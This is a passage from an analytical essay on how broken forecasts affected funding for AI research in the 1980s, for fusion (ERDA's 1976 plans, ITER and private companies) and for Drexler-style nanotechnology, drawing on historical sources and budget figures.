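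Haigh gives no annual figures for AI grants, which would be a better test. He accepts that any slowdown at ARPA would have hurt the elite laboratories most, and mentions that its funding for a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute ended. People from these laboratories also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. It seems likely that a few rich laboratories struggled for a decade while interest in AI spread to many poorer ones, and that the history was written by the people who had lost the most.

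### Expert systems and the fear of Japan

The boom of the 1980s was much larger, and nobody disputes that it collapsed. It began with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by applying rules. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviews the specialist and turns the answers into rules, such as one linking certain symptoms to a likely infection. The engineer then tries the program on test cases, traces each mistake to the rules that produced it, and asks the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who led this research at Stanford, claimed that a program with a few hundred good rules could match a professional's judgement.

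One system seemed to prove him right. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used a program called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order required. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, and almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems mentioned it. One entrepreneur remembered about one new company appearing each week.

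Government money followed, largely because of competition from Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to develop computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. It eventually spent roughly $400 million on the project. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the US government invested heavily in expert systems. Britain started the Alvey programme, and Europe started ESPRIT. Lam thinks the Japanese project was the main reason AI recovered in Britain after Lighthill.

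DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over ten years. The agency told Congress that the research would have direct military uses, and chose a self-driving vehicle as one of its test cases. The plan assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware. Unlike ARPA's generous funding in the 1960s, the program gave researchers a public goal, and anyone could see whether they had reached it.

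### McDermott's worst case

The American AI association held a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" at its 1984 meeting, when companies were hiring almost anyone with a few months' experience in the field. Drew McDermott, the Yale researcher who warned his colleagues about their promises, described a worst case that might happen within five years if expectations stayed so high, but called it unlikely. Haigh writes in *Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for a talk on the history of the field, that "all that happened by 1989", though he follows this with an unexplained "but".

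The "but" is needed. In July 1990 the Wall Street Journal ran a headline about the American AI industry, quoted in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, that announced "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks". An industry needs to exist to make cutbacks. McDermott's predictions did not all do equally well:

| What McDermott feared | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles "fail to roll" | Mostly true. DARPA gave up its flagship vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing. Its speech recognition research went well. |
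| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere | Mostly true. Its researchers built working machines, but the machines found almost no market. |
| Japan's government immediately gets out of computing | False. It paid for the project until the planned end in 1992. |
| Every startup fails | False as stated. Many failed, but some were still trading in 1990. |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Partly true. Many companies gave up on expert systems, but DEC was still using its own in 1989. |
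| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | False. Funding shrank in the United States but did not vanish, and it rose in South Korea. |
| Everybody renames their research | Partly true. Some researchers worked under names such as "machine learning". |

McDermott correctly predicted the direction and roughly the timing, which is impressive for a forecast made during a boom. He was wrong mainly where he used words like "every" and "immediately", as people tend to do when describing a worst case. Later accounts have exaggerated the collapse. AI was gaining ground even in the classroom, and in 1991 the ACM and another professional society recommended that every computer science student learn some AI.

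### Why the money went

DARPA's retreat is the clearest case of a missed promise leading to a cut. The agency had promised a vehicle that proved disappointing, and its leaders quietly turned to other work. The Reagan administration's budget cuts at the time were also a cause. Good progress in speech recognition, which was part of the same programme, suggests that results mattered, but it did not save the programme as a whole.

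Companies that bought expert systems had a more practical complaint. They had expected to need fewer experts, but had to hire new ones to maintain the software. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems and their rules. DEC could probably afford them. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, far below the $40 million DEC claimed to be saving. But a smaller manufacturer might need many of the same specialists and have much less to save, and the boom had pushed up specialists' wages. DEC's XCON was therefore a poor guide to what most customers could expect, even if the claimed savings were accurate.

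Cheaper hardware ruined a third group. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language many AI researchers used. By the late 1980s, ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough for much less money. The makers of specialised machines would have been in trouble even if AI had been thriving, since AI researchers had good reason to buy the cheaper ones.

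Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and also began as a bold idea that many people thought impractical. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built prototypes, and startups with close ties to universities sold the software. Oracle, the best known of these startups, became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Bold promises clearly did not doom a technology. Companies kept buying databases because they were worth having, but most companies that tried expert systems found that the systems weren't worth having.

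The promises still made the fall worse. Without them, many companies would never have set up an AI group, and fewer would have had expert systems to abandon. A more modest sales pitch would have left fewer disappointed customers, though the software would have been just as hard to maintain. The promises therefore explain the size of the boom better than they explain why companies stopped buying.

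Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when AI was in disgrace in the United States. This complicates any account that blames the technology alone, since Korean researchers could read about the same failures as everyone else. Perhaps their funders were still building up a field that the Americans had overbuilt, in which case we can learn little from the comparison about how Americans should have behaved. But the Korean case shows that the failures of expert systems did not force every government to stop funding AI.

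### The danger of having few funders

Broken promises explain more of the funding collapse in the late 1980s than of the earlier cuts, and in that collapse they explain DARPA's decisions better than private companies' decisions. Machine translation lost its funding mainly because it was poor value and few people needed it. In Britain, Lighthill drew a good argument from old forecasts, but he had others, and the council may already have known what conclusion it wanted. The evidence that broken promises caused the cuts to American AI funding in the 1970s is weak.

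In each of these episodes, a handful of people could do a great deal of harm. Haigh argues that AI was so exposed because it was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers, and for decades produced little that anyone could sell. Researchers therefore had to persuade a few rich sponsors that a spectacular success was near. Depending on so few funders encouraged them to overpromise and made it harder for them to survive being caught.

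The number of funders can greatly affect a field's risk of losing all its funding at once. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of abandoning a field in a given year. A field with one funder then has a 20% chance of losing everything. A field with five equal funders loses the same amount on average, but if they decide independently, the chance that all five leave in the same year is about one in 3,000.

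Funders seldom decide independently. They read the same reviews, or hear about them from people who have not read them, as Lam describes. By the mid-1980s AI had many more backers than in the 1960s, including several governments and large corporations. But many of them had joined in response to Japan or because others were joining, and they could all leave over the same bad news.

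## Was fusion late because the forecasts were wrong or because the money did not come?

Fusion, like early AI, relied for decades on a few government funders. In 1976 its planners published several possible dates for a working reactor, each with a budget attached, which the founders of AI never did. Fusion researchers who blame missed dates on a lack of money can therefore point to a funding condition that the planners stated in advance.

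A fusion power station has to heat deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to more than 100 million degrees and keep them together long enough for their nuclei to merge. Most designs hold the hot gas, or plasma, with magnets, usually in a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak, while others crush a pellet of fuel with lasers. Neutrons carry away about 80% of the energy. A blanket around the chamber must turn that energy into heat to drive a turbine, and must also use the neutrons to make fresh tritium from lithium, because almost no tritium occurs naturally. Researchers measure progress by Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. Breakeven, a Q of 1, is a major achievement for an experiment, but a power station needs a Q above 10 to run its own equipment and have electricity left to sell. It must also work for years without its walls failing.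 The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, fires between one and three times a day. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory told Gizmodo that a laser power station would need about ten shots a second.

### Five programmes, each with a date and a price

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) ran American energy research in the mid-1970s. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) describes five programmes, which differ mainly in how fast the government would spend money. The goal of each is a demonstration reactor, a plant developed enough for electricity companies to judge whether to buy one. The plan gives its costs in 1978 dollars.

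| Programme | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No total | No average |
| II. Moderate growth | Early 21st century (costed to 2005) | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| IV. Accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.55 billion |

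Moderate growth would have cost more in total than the aggressive or accelerated programmes, because laboratories and staff have to be paid for every year until the reactor runs. Only the crash programme would have cost much more. The planners seem to have thought of fusion as a job of roughly known size that the country could finish sooner by spending faster.

The planners wrote that the dates depended on results in physics and engineering as well as on money. They scheduled a review of the tokamak for 1979 that would rate its prospects good, fair or poor. If the reviewers waited until 1983 to choose the next machine, the reactor planned for 1998 might not run until 2004.

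Even the 1998 date left little room for surprises. It required engineers to build three large machines beyond those already planned, in 1979–85, 1985–91 and 1991–98. They would have started each machine in about the year the previous one began working, before anyone could learn much from it.

### What Congress paid

*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists Congress's annual funding for magnetic fusion. From 1978 to 1998, the funding totalled about $11.1 billion in 2000 dollars, or roughly $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, which is 29% of what the aggressive programme needed. In 1998, when the demonstration reactor was due, Congress provided about $100 million in 1978 dollars. At that rate, providing the remaining $11 billion would have taken another 110 years.

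Funding fell short mostly after 1985. Between 1978 and 1985, Congress provided about 84% of the budget for moderate growth, which was close to the funding planned for a reactor in the early 21st century. From 1986 to 1998, it provided about 26%.

The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed in October 1980, set targets of 1990 for an engineering test device and 2000 for a demonstration plant. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes the Act as a call for a 20-year, $20 billion effort. Dean, who had chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, saw the Act as turning that plan into law.

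However, the Act only authorised the programme. Congress has to appropriate money separately each year, and it never appropriated enough to meet the 2000 target. Ronald Reagan became president three months after Carter signed the Act, and declared the energy crisis over. In 1982 fusion's budget rose by about 8% after inflation, but it then began a long decline. The United States built none of the three large machines needed to meet the 1998 date.

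Congress thus accepted the promise and even wrote the expected result into law, but it did not provide most of the money that the promise-requirement cycle depends on. Rowberg, who worked for Congress's research service and had less reason than Dean to defend the fusion programme, thinks that with full funding a demonstration plant might have been running on the 1976 schedule.

The public was less likely to know about the condition. In 1979 Congress's audit office, the GAO, complained that officials were making optimistic statements about fusion without explaining that it was a long-term option with unknown commercial potential. The planners had recorded their conditions properly, but people who heard only the officials' statements could reasonably think that scientists had promised them a power station.

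### Did the missed dates cause the cuts?

In the 1970s, Congress reacted to slips by offering more money. In 1974, officials moved the expected date for a demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. The congressional committee on atomic energy increased the programme's authorised budget and told officials to hurry. In 1976, they moved the date again, to between 2005 and 2010. The committee called this slippage "unacceptable" and added more money. Between 1971 and 1977, the fusion budget grew more than sixfold after inflation.

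In 1984, officials said practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away. The House Appropriations Committee was again concerned, but this time it told them to concentrate on basic science before moving on to engineering. The budget fell by about 30% after inflation over the next three years.

Paz-Soldan argues that one difference was the falling price of oil. *Reflections on Fusion's History* (Conn, 1999) argues that outside events caused all of fusion's large gains and losses in funding. On Conn's account, scientific success brought only gradual increases and perhaps kept the budget from falling further in bad times.

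The slips also differed in size. A funder may pay to get a reactor back on schedule if it is five years late, but has to reconsider what the money is for if the reactor is half a century away. Rowberg treats the realisation that fusion would take decades, along with cheaper energy, as a turning point in Congress. The missed dates probably contributed to the decline, but mainly after the country stopped feeling it needed fusion soon. Congress cut the budget again in 1995, from $373 million to $244 million, mainly to reduce federal spending.

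### What happened when the money came

If money were the whole explanation, the steps that governments did pay for should have arrived roughly on time. Several did not.

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that, with adequate funding, it could demonstrate the scientific feasibility of fusion by 1980. Congress gave it more than it asked for, and its budget rose greatly during the 1970s, but it did not meet the 1980 date. As with de Grey's forecasts about ageing, nobody had said how much funding would be adequate, so a defender could still call a sixfold increase too little.

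The government also paid for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which Congress expected to be the first major demonstration of breakeven. ERDA had scheduled it to start in mid-1981, and it started at the end of 1982, a modest delay for a machine of its kind. In the 1990s, it and JET, a European tokamak in England, each produced more than 10 million watts of fusion power. Yet by 2000, the highest Q any tokamak had reached with deuterium and tritium was about 0.6, below the breakeven value of 1.

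Fusion was late partly because of physics that nobody had been able to test in 1976. In the early 1980s researchers found that when they heated a tokamak's plasma more strongly, it lost its heat faster. In 1982 a German team discovered a state of the plasma that recovered some of this loss. ERDA's planners had known that the plasma might behave differently at higher temperatures and had included experiments to find out, but they could not know how much the results would delay them.

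The National Ignition Facility is a cleaner test, because the American nuclear weapons programme paid for it and money was much easier to get there. Dean wrote in 2004 that this multi-billion-dollar laser was meant to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. It did so in December 2022, about twelve years late. The laser, the largest in the world, was ready in 2009, but the pellets did not collapse as evenly as some of the world's best computer simulations had predicted.

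### ITER, always nine or ten years away

The largest test is ITER, a giant tokamak in the south of France meant to reach a Q of 10. It grew out of a 1985 summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In 2006 its members, the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, Japan, India and South Korea, signed an agreement to build it.

ITER's builders expected to switch the reactor on in 2016. In 2010 they moved the date to 2019, and in 2016 to 2025, the date given in Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed starting research in 2034. Each of these four dates was nine or ten years away at the time. The builders were not waiting for a lucky discovery, so the fact that the wait never shrank is evidence against their schedules.

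The slip from 2025 to 2034 is a little less bad than it looks, because the old schedule began with a brief, weak test of an incomplete machine, while the new one begins with a more complete machine that can do real research. The experiments that matter most, those with deuterium and tritium, slipped four years, from 2035 to 2039, in a schedule that was only eight years old.

ITER has taken much longer and cost far more than its members first planned. They expected to spend about €5 billion on construction. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion, as Feore reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power* (2026). Inflation accounts for some of the difference, and the two figures do not cover quite the same things, but the overrun is still large.

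Money was sometimes short. In 2008 Congress withheld nearly all of the American contribution to ITER for the year. But the latest delay came largely from the pandemic and faulty parts. Engineers found that sections of the steel vessel did not fit together accurately enough to weld, and that cooling pipes had cracked. Each member makes some of the parts in its own factories so that its companies gain experience. This arrangement makes such mistakes more likely and harder to fix.

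Assembly has gone better since the new schedule. The sixth of the vessel's nine modules went in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the seventh followed in late November, with the last two due by about mid-2027. This is good evidence that the engineers have solved the problem with the vessel, but weaker evidence that ITER will meet its 2034 target, since people who have just admitted to a nine-year delay have every reason to set an easier schedule.

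### How much of the delay money explains

The funding defence is right about the main point. The 1976 planners said how much money they would need to meet their 1998 date, and Congress provided less than a third of it, so their forecast was never tested. It is unfair to cite that date as proof that fusion scientists cannot forecast.

But even with full funding, a demonstration reactor would probably have arrived well after 1998, though quite possibly before now. The schedule needed three new machines in a row to each work almost immediately, while a well-funded laser reached ignition twelve years late and a well-funded tokamak never reached breakeven.

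ITER may be a poor guide to what a determined national programme would have done. Engineers built JET in about six years, and the American plan included rival designs and test facilities for materials, so a failure in one place need not have stopped everything. This makes a delay of decades less likely if the plan had been fully funded. However, the United States was never the only country paying for fusion research. ERDA estimated that it accounted for about a third of the world's effort in 1976. By 2000 Europe and Japan each had much larger programmes than the Americans, but neither built a demonstration reactor.

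### What the forecasts looked like from year to year

The physicist David Rose predicted in 1968 that full-scale development could start within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years later. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, remembers the predicted wait growing with the age of the programme. After ten years of research the reactor was ten years away, after twenty years it was twenty years away, and so on.

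A review by Takeda, Keeley and Managi in 2023 gives a better record than anyone's memory. They collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that said how far away fusion was, and fitted curves to the answers. Adding each wait to its year gives the date that a typical publication implied:

| Year | Years until fusion power | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| About 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
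| About 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

Between 1993 and 2013 the implied date for fusion slipped by 28 years, so fusion was eight years further away at the end of the period than at the start. From 2013 to 2023 the date did not move, as should happen if people forecast well and nothing unexpected occurs. The joke that fusion is always 30 years away implies that the date slips by one year every year, which is too little for the first period and too much for the second. Turchi's rule does not fit either, since it would have put fusion about 50 years away in 2003.

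These figures are uncertain, partly because the review was not systematic and may have missed publications that would change the curve. The researchers also counted quotations from earlier work as forecasts, assuming that a writer who repeats a number probably agrees with it. A journalist who repeated the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away could therefore have added a 30-year forecast to the data. With only 45 publications, a few enthusiastic articles near the end could also change the curve considerably.

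The text also seems to contain a mistake. The researchers fitted straight lines as well as curves, and give slopes of −0.43 for the first fusion electricity and −0.25 for the first commercial plant. They reverse the two in the next sentence, where the wait shortens by 2.5 years per decade for first electricity and 4.3 years for a commercial plant. If forecasters had kept to one date, the wait would have shortened by ten years per decade. Whichever version is right, the typical forecast date therefore slipped by about six to seven and a half years per decade over the whole period.

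Forecasts of when fusion would first produce electricity were most pessimistic in 2006, a decade after the deepest American funding cuts, and became more optimistic as private companies entered the field. This pattern fits the view that dates depend on funding, but it also fits the possibility that people who are raising money give shorter dates. Takeda and his colleagues could not tell whether the companies were causing the progress or benefiting from it. Takeda co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, a fusion engineering company, so he has an interest in the optimistic reading, although he published the numbers that let others check it.

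### Living without a date

Once the 2000 target was out of reach, American officials chose a later one. In 1990 government advisers proposed 2025 for a demonstration plant and 2040 for a commercial one. They also proposed nearly doubling the budget by 1996. In 1995 a presidential panel found these goals reasonable if the money was available, the American Institute of Physics reported at the time. Congress made its large cut the same year, and the programme soon had no target date.

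From then on, fusion was treated mostly as a science. It moved to a different part of the federal budget, and a White House budget official said in 1999 that he would judge it by the same standards as high-energy physics. Researchers could now succeed by improving their understanding of plasmas, which they were already doing, without having to build a power station. This kept the programme going at a much lower level. Dean thought too much had been lost, because the engineering side had shrunk to a "skeleton". Dropping the target date may also remove the reason to do dull work that only a power station needs, such as testing wall materials.

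Researchers could report progress on intermediate milestones such as higher temperatures, longer confinement and a rising Q. Rowberg notes that the fusion power produced in tokamaks rose by a factor of nearly one trillion in about 30 years. Congress seems to have accepted this kind of progress as a reason to continue, even after it had given up asking for dates.

ITER also protected the field by being hard to leave. The United States withdrew in 1998, when ITER was still a design and members had little to lose by leaving, and rejoined in 2003. Once members had begun making parts that fit no other machine, withdrawing would have wasted their own investment and damaged everyone else's. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in the project despite European sanctions. If ITER can survive that conflict, it can probably survive another missed date.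 Unfortunately, the same feature makes it hard for members to stop paying, even if they come to think the money would do more good elsewhere.

Officials are still careful about dates. The European Commission's fusion strategy of December 2026 sets 2034 as the deadline for having regulations, industrial support and finance in place so that companies can build power plants. As Feore points out, this is not a target for generating electricity.

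### Private companies bring back the short date

By contrast, the companies that have entered fusion since about 2010 give target years because they compete for investors who want their money back within a reasonable time.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, is building a tokamak called SPARC with unusually strong magnets. When it raised $1.8 billion in 2021, the company expected that by 2025 SPARC would produce more energy than it took to heat the plasma. It missed that date, and by early 2026 it was aiming to switch the machine on in 2027. In August, Shankland (2026) still argued in a company blog post, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that SPARC would be the next machine after the National Ignition Facility to pass breakeven.

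Investors are still funding fusion despite the slip. In July 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced another $1 billion in funding, which brought its total to about $4 billion. The round was the largest by any fusion company since Commonwealth's own in 2021.

Helion, a company in Washington state, set itself a harder task. It said in 2021 that its Polaris machine would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but Polaris did not do so that year. In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, and it is now building a plant called Orion to do this. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported on 8 September that the company was hedging about when it would sell power, though *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (TechSpot, 2026) still gave 2028 as Helion's plan later that month.

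Helion had raised $465 million in June at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to Proctor (2026) in *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*. A week after Neuhauser's report, the company announced that the round had grown to $500 million. Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, mentions the uncertainty about the Microsoft date in her headline, so the doubts were public. Some of the new investors may have committed earlier, but they did not pull out.

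Congress also reacted to slips in the 1970s by paying more. The reason then was oil, and now it is largely data centres' demand for electricity, which Paz-Soldan gives as a reason to want fusion soon. If that demand weakens, or another source meets it cheaply, investors may become much less patient about dates. The public may be less patient already. When Takeda asked 4,000 people in Japan how long fusion electricity would take, the most common answer, chosen by about 27%, was "within 10 years". He worries that people expect it before the industry is ready.

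### Paying for results

The American government can support these companies without relying on their dates. Under its milestone-based programme, which made its first awards to eight companies in 2023, a company and the Energy Department agree on a series of technical targets and a payment for each. The company first does the work with its own money, and the government pays only if the company reaches the target. Paz-Soldan says that officials modelled the programme on the one that helped to build SpaceX, the rocket company, and thinks the fusion programme needs to grow.

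Paying a company only after it meets a target puts most of the cost of a slip on the company and its investors, who chose to believe the date. It also gives the company a reason to set honest targets. ERDA's 1976 plan had reviews at fixed points too, but its laboratories needed government money before they could do the work, so Congress had to decide in advance whether to trust them.

The method suits companies that can already raise private money, which may also be the ones that make the boldest promises. The first awards came to only $46 million, about 1% of what Commonwealth Fusion Systems alone has raised, so investors will have much more influence than officials over what companies say. Companies may also prefer targets they know they can reach. The difficulty is greatest near the end, when parts that succeeded separately have to work together in one machine. The magnets, walls, fuel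 supply and heat extraction can each pass their own test, but the plant may still fail because a wall that survives the neutrons makes too little tritium, or because repairs shut the plant down for too long.

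## How nanotechnology kept its funding after dropping its founding promise

Nanotechnology kept its funding after its goal changed, unlike fusion research, which kept its goal but lost much of its money. The word "nanotechnology" first became popular as the name for machines that would build things out of individual molecules. Nobody has built such a machine, but the American government has spent about $45 billion since 2001 on research called nanotechnology.

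### Drexler's machines

K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT, described a machine called an "assembler" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chemists usually mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, much as a factory robot fits a part. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's description of a factory smaller than a living cell. It might contain a million atoms and ten thousand moving parts, with conveyor belts inside and arms outside for building copies of itself.

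The copying mattered because one machine of that size would take far too long to make anything visible. But if an assembler and all its descendants kept copying themselves, about 66 doublings would produce a kilogram of them. If nothing stopped them, fewer than 50 more doublings would use up as much carbon as all living things contain. Drexler thought assemblers could end pollution, greatly extend life and open up the solar system. He also warned that an escaped replicator could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario people came to call grey goo.

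Drexler gave only loose dates. The roboticist Hans Moravec, reviewing the book, reported that Drexler expected these developments in under fifty years, or before about 2036. In 1993 Drexler told Wired to expect "remarkable results around 2015", according to Elon University, which collects old predictions. He predicted that devices would shrink to the size of molecules and that a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. A phone sold in 2015 could do about as much arithmetic as a few of those supercomputers. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who supported Drexler, wrote in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003) that he expected molecular assembly by the 2020s.

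Drexler's method gave little basis for any of these dates. He worked out what the laws of physics would allow, and the economist Robin Hanson points out in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, that we can infer little from this about how fast people will achieve it. Hanson thinks Drexler's main conclusions are compatible with several more centuries of ordinary progress.

### What the government paid for

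In March 1999 Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation (NSF) proposed a national nanotechnology programme to the White House. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 and said some of its goals might take twenty years or more. The initiative coordinates government agencies' spending on nanotechnology but makes no grants itself. It defines nanotechnology as understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre).

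This definition depends mainly on size and does not mention building assemblers, so chemists making tiny particles and engineers shrinking transistors could both qualify. Borup and Konrad call nanotechnology an umbrella term that gathered work from existing fields such as materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry. Scientists in these fields were adopting a label that was in favour, whereas some AI researchers had renamed their work to escape a discredited one. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, describes physicists, chemists and others competing to define the word because each field wanted a share of the money.

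Lawmakers seem to have thought they were investing in Drexler's vision rather than in stain-resistant trousers, as The New Atlantis (2004), a journal sympathetic to him, argued. One senator compared nanotechnology to building a sculpture atom by atom. Yet virtually all the money went to what the journal called "far more mundane" research.

In the promise-requirement cycle, funders and researchers translate a vague promise into definite tasks. For nanotechnology, they chose tasks that many researchers already knew how to do. That made failure much less likely, but it also meant that success would provide little evidence about whether Drexler was right.

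### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms), was a leading advocate of the national programme. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his interest in nanotechnology, but he came to think that assemblers were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about this.

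Smalley had claimed in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, which carry out reactions and build proteins in cells, work without them. His devices would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together.

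Smalley focused on the comparison with enzymes. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and so cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things make a vast range of materials, but they cannot make steel or silicon crystals. If Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries, and Smalley asked him to explain it.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would keep molecules apart until bringing them together in the right place, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms have to move along a particular path that a simple push cannot control. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was "a very, very short list".

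Smalley was too sure that the idea was impossible. Three years earlier, experimenters had used the tip of a scanning microscope to drive every step of a simple organic reaction. But he had found the weak point in Drexler's case, which was that Drexler had designs for individual reactions, while a factory would need a large set of reactions that worked together, millions of times over, almost without error. Drexler defended the idea mostly by appealing to general principles and to his 1992 technical book. Neither man could point to an experiment that would settle the matter.

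Drexler and Smalley debated whether molecular assemblers were possible, not when they would be built. Drexler ended his first letter with Smalley's own saying that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and one who calls it impossible is probably wrong. Drexler used this against Smalley, who called assemblers impossible, but it also implied that Drexler was probably underestimating how long they would take.

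Smalley ended the exchange by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He described a visit to schools near Houston and said he had read the 30 best student essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of those students assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of that group were deeply worried about them.

### How Drexler lost his place

Drexler thought Smalley's real fear was for the field's funding, and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, said the same. Smalley did believe that frightening speculation threatened public support. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published a widely read essay on the dangers of new technology, and in 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about nanotechnology's dangers.

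Congress was apparently not frightened, since the initiative's budget rose from $464 million in 2001 (a figure from the market research firm Plunkett Research) to about $1.1 billion in 2005. The fears may never have been strong enough to matter, or eminent scientists may have reassured officials by telling them that the machines were impossible.

Drexler's position was already weakening before the exchange that is often treated as the moment of his defeat. In November 1998 he could still get Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to give the main speech at his institute's conference. Four months later, MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) asked whether the field would leave him behind. By the time of the letters he had begun to call his goal "molecular manufacturing", because other people were using "nanotechnology" for so many things. In 2004 Ed Regis's profile in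 Wired called him "an industry outcast".

In 2004 Drexler published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines and could be safe. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports that he also told GiveWell his proposal did not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object. Neither step seems to have helped him much. In a 2006 preface to his *Engines of Creation*, he complained that the subject had been taboo in the United States for a decade. If so, the taboo began several years before the exchange with Smalley.

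### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review. Two days after the letters appeared, a new law ordered one, but its subject was whether molecular *self-assembly* could be used in manufacturing. In self-assembly, the parts come together by themselves, as water molecules do when they form ice, whereas Drexler wanted machines to put them in place.

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) easily answered the question Congress had asked, because manufacturers were already using self-assembly to make materials and simple devices. Self-assembly is much less suited to complicated products because it cannot correct mistakes. If each part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, about 37% of objects with a thousand parts would come out perfect, but only about one in 22,000 of those with ten thousand parts, the number in Drexler's assembler.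 Factories avoid this problem by sorting parts and correcting errors as they go.

The committee also chose to consider Drexler's idea. It found that his arguments used accepted science but described devices that nobody could yet build. Calculations could show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it, so they did not amount to a research plan. The committee compared this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, which proved right, but also to studies of space elevators.

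It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such manufacturing "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. It did not go as far as Smalley, who had called such manufacturing "impossible". But it gave officials no reason to start the large engineering programme that Drexler wanted, and they could fairly say that he had not yet told them what to build first.

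The committee did offer one conditional forecast. If the smallest feature that chip factories could mass-produce, then 90 nanometres wide, kept halving every five years, it would reach the size of atoms after eight halvings. That would take about 40 years, until around 2046. The committee added that progress might depend on inventions nobody could foresee.

### A trillion dollars of what?

The initiative's supporters also made an economic promise. In 2000 an NSF workshop report forecast that the world market for nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. Unlike Drexler's promise, this one specified an amount and a date, and its backers eventually declared that they had met it early.

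In 2004 the consulting firm Lux Research counted $158 billion of nanotechnology sales, but less than $13 billion came from newer nanotechnology. The other 92% came from established products and processes such as microchips and strong alloys. Lux still predicted that products containing the newer kind would bring in $2.6 trillion in 2014, about 15% of the world's manufacturing output. The National Research Council could not verify the basis for these figures. Assembly's *Nanotech Frontiers* reports that Lux expected sales of the basic nanomaterials to reach only $13 billion, or 0.5% of the $2.6 trillion.

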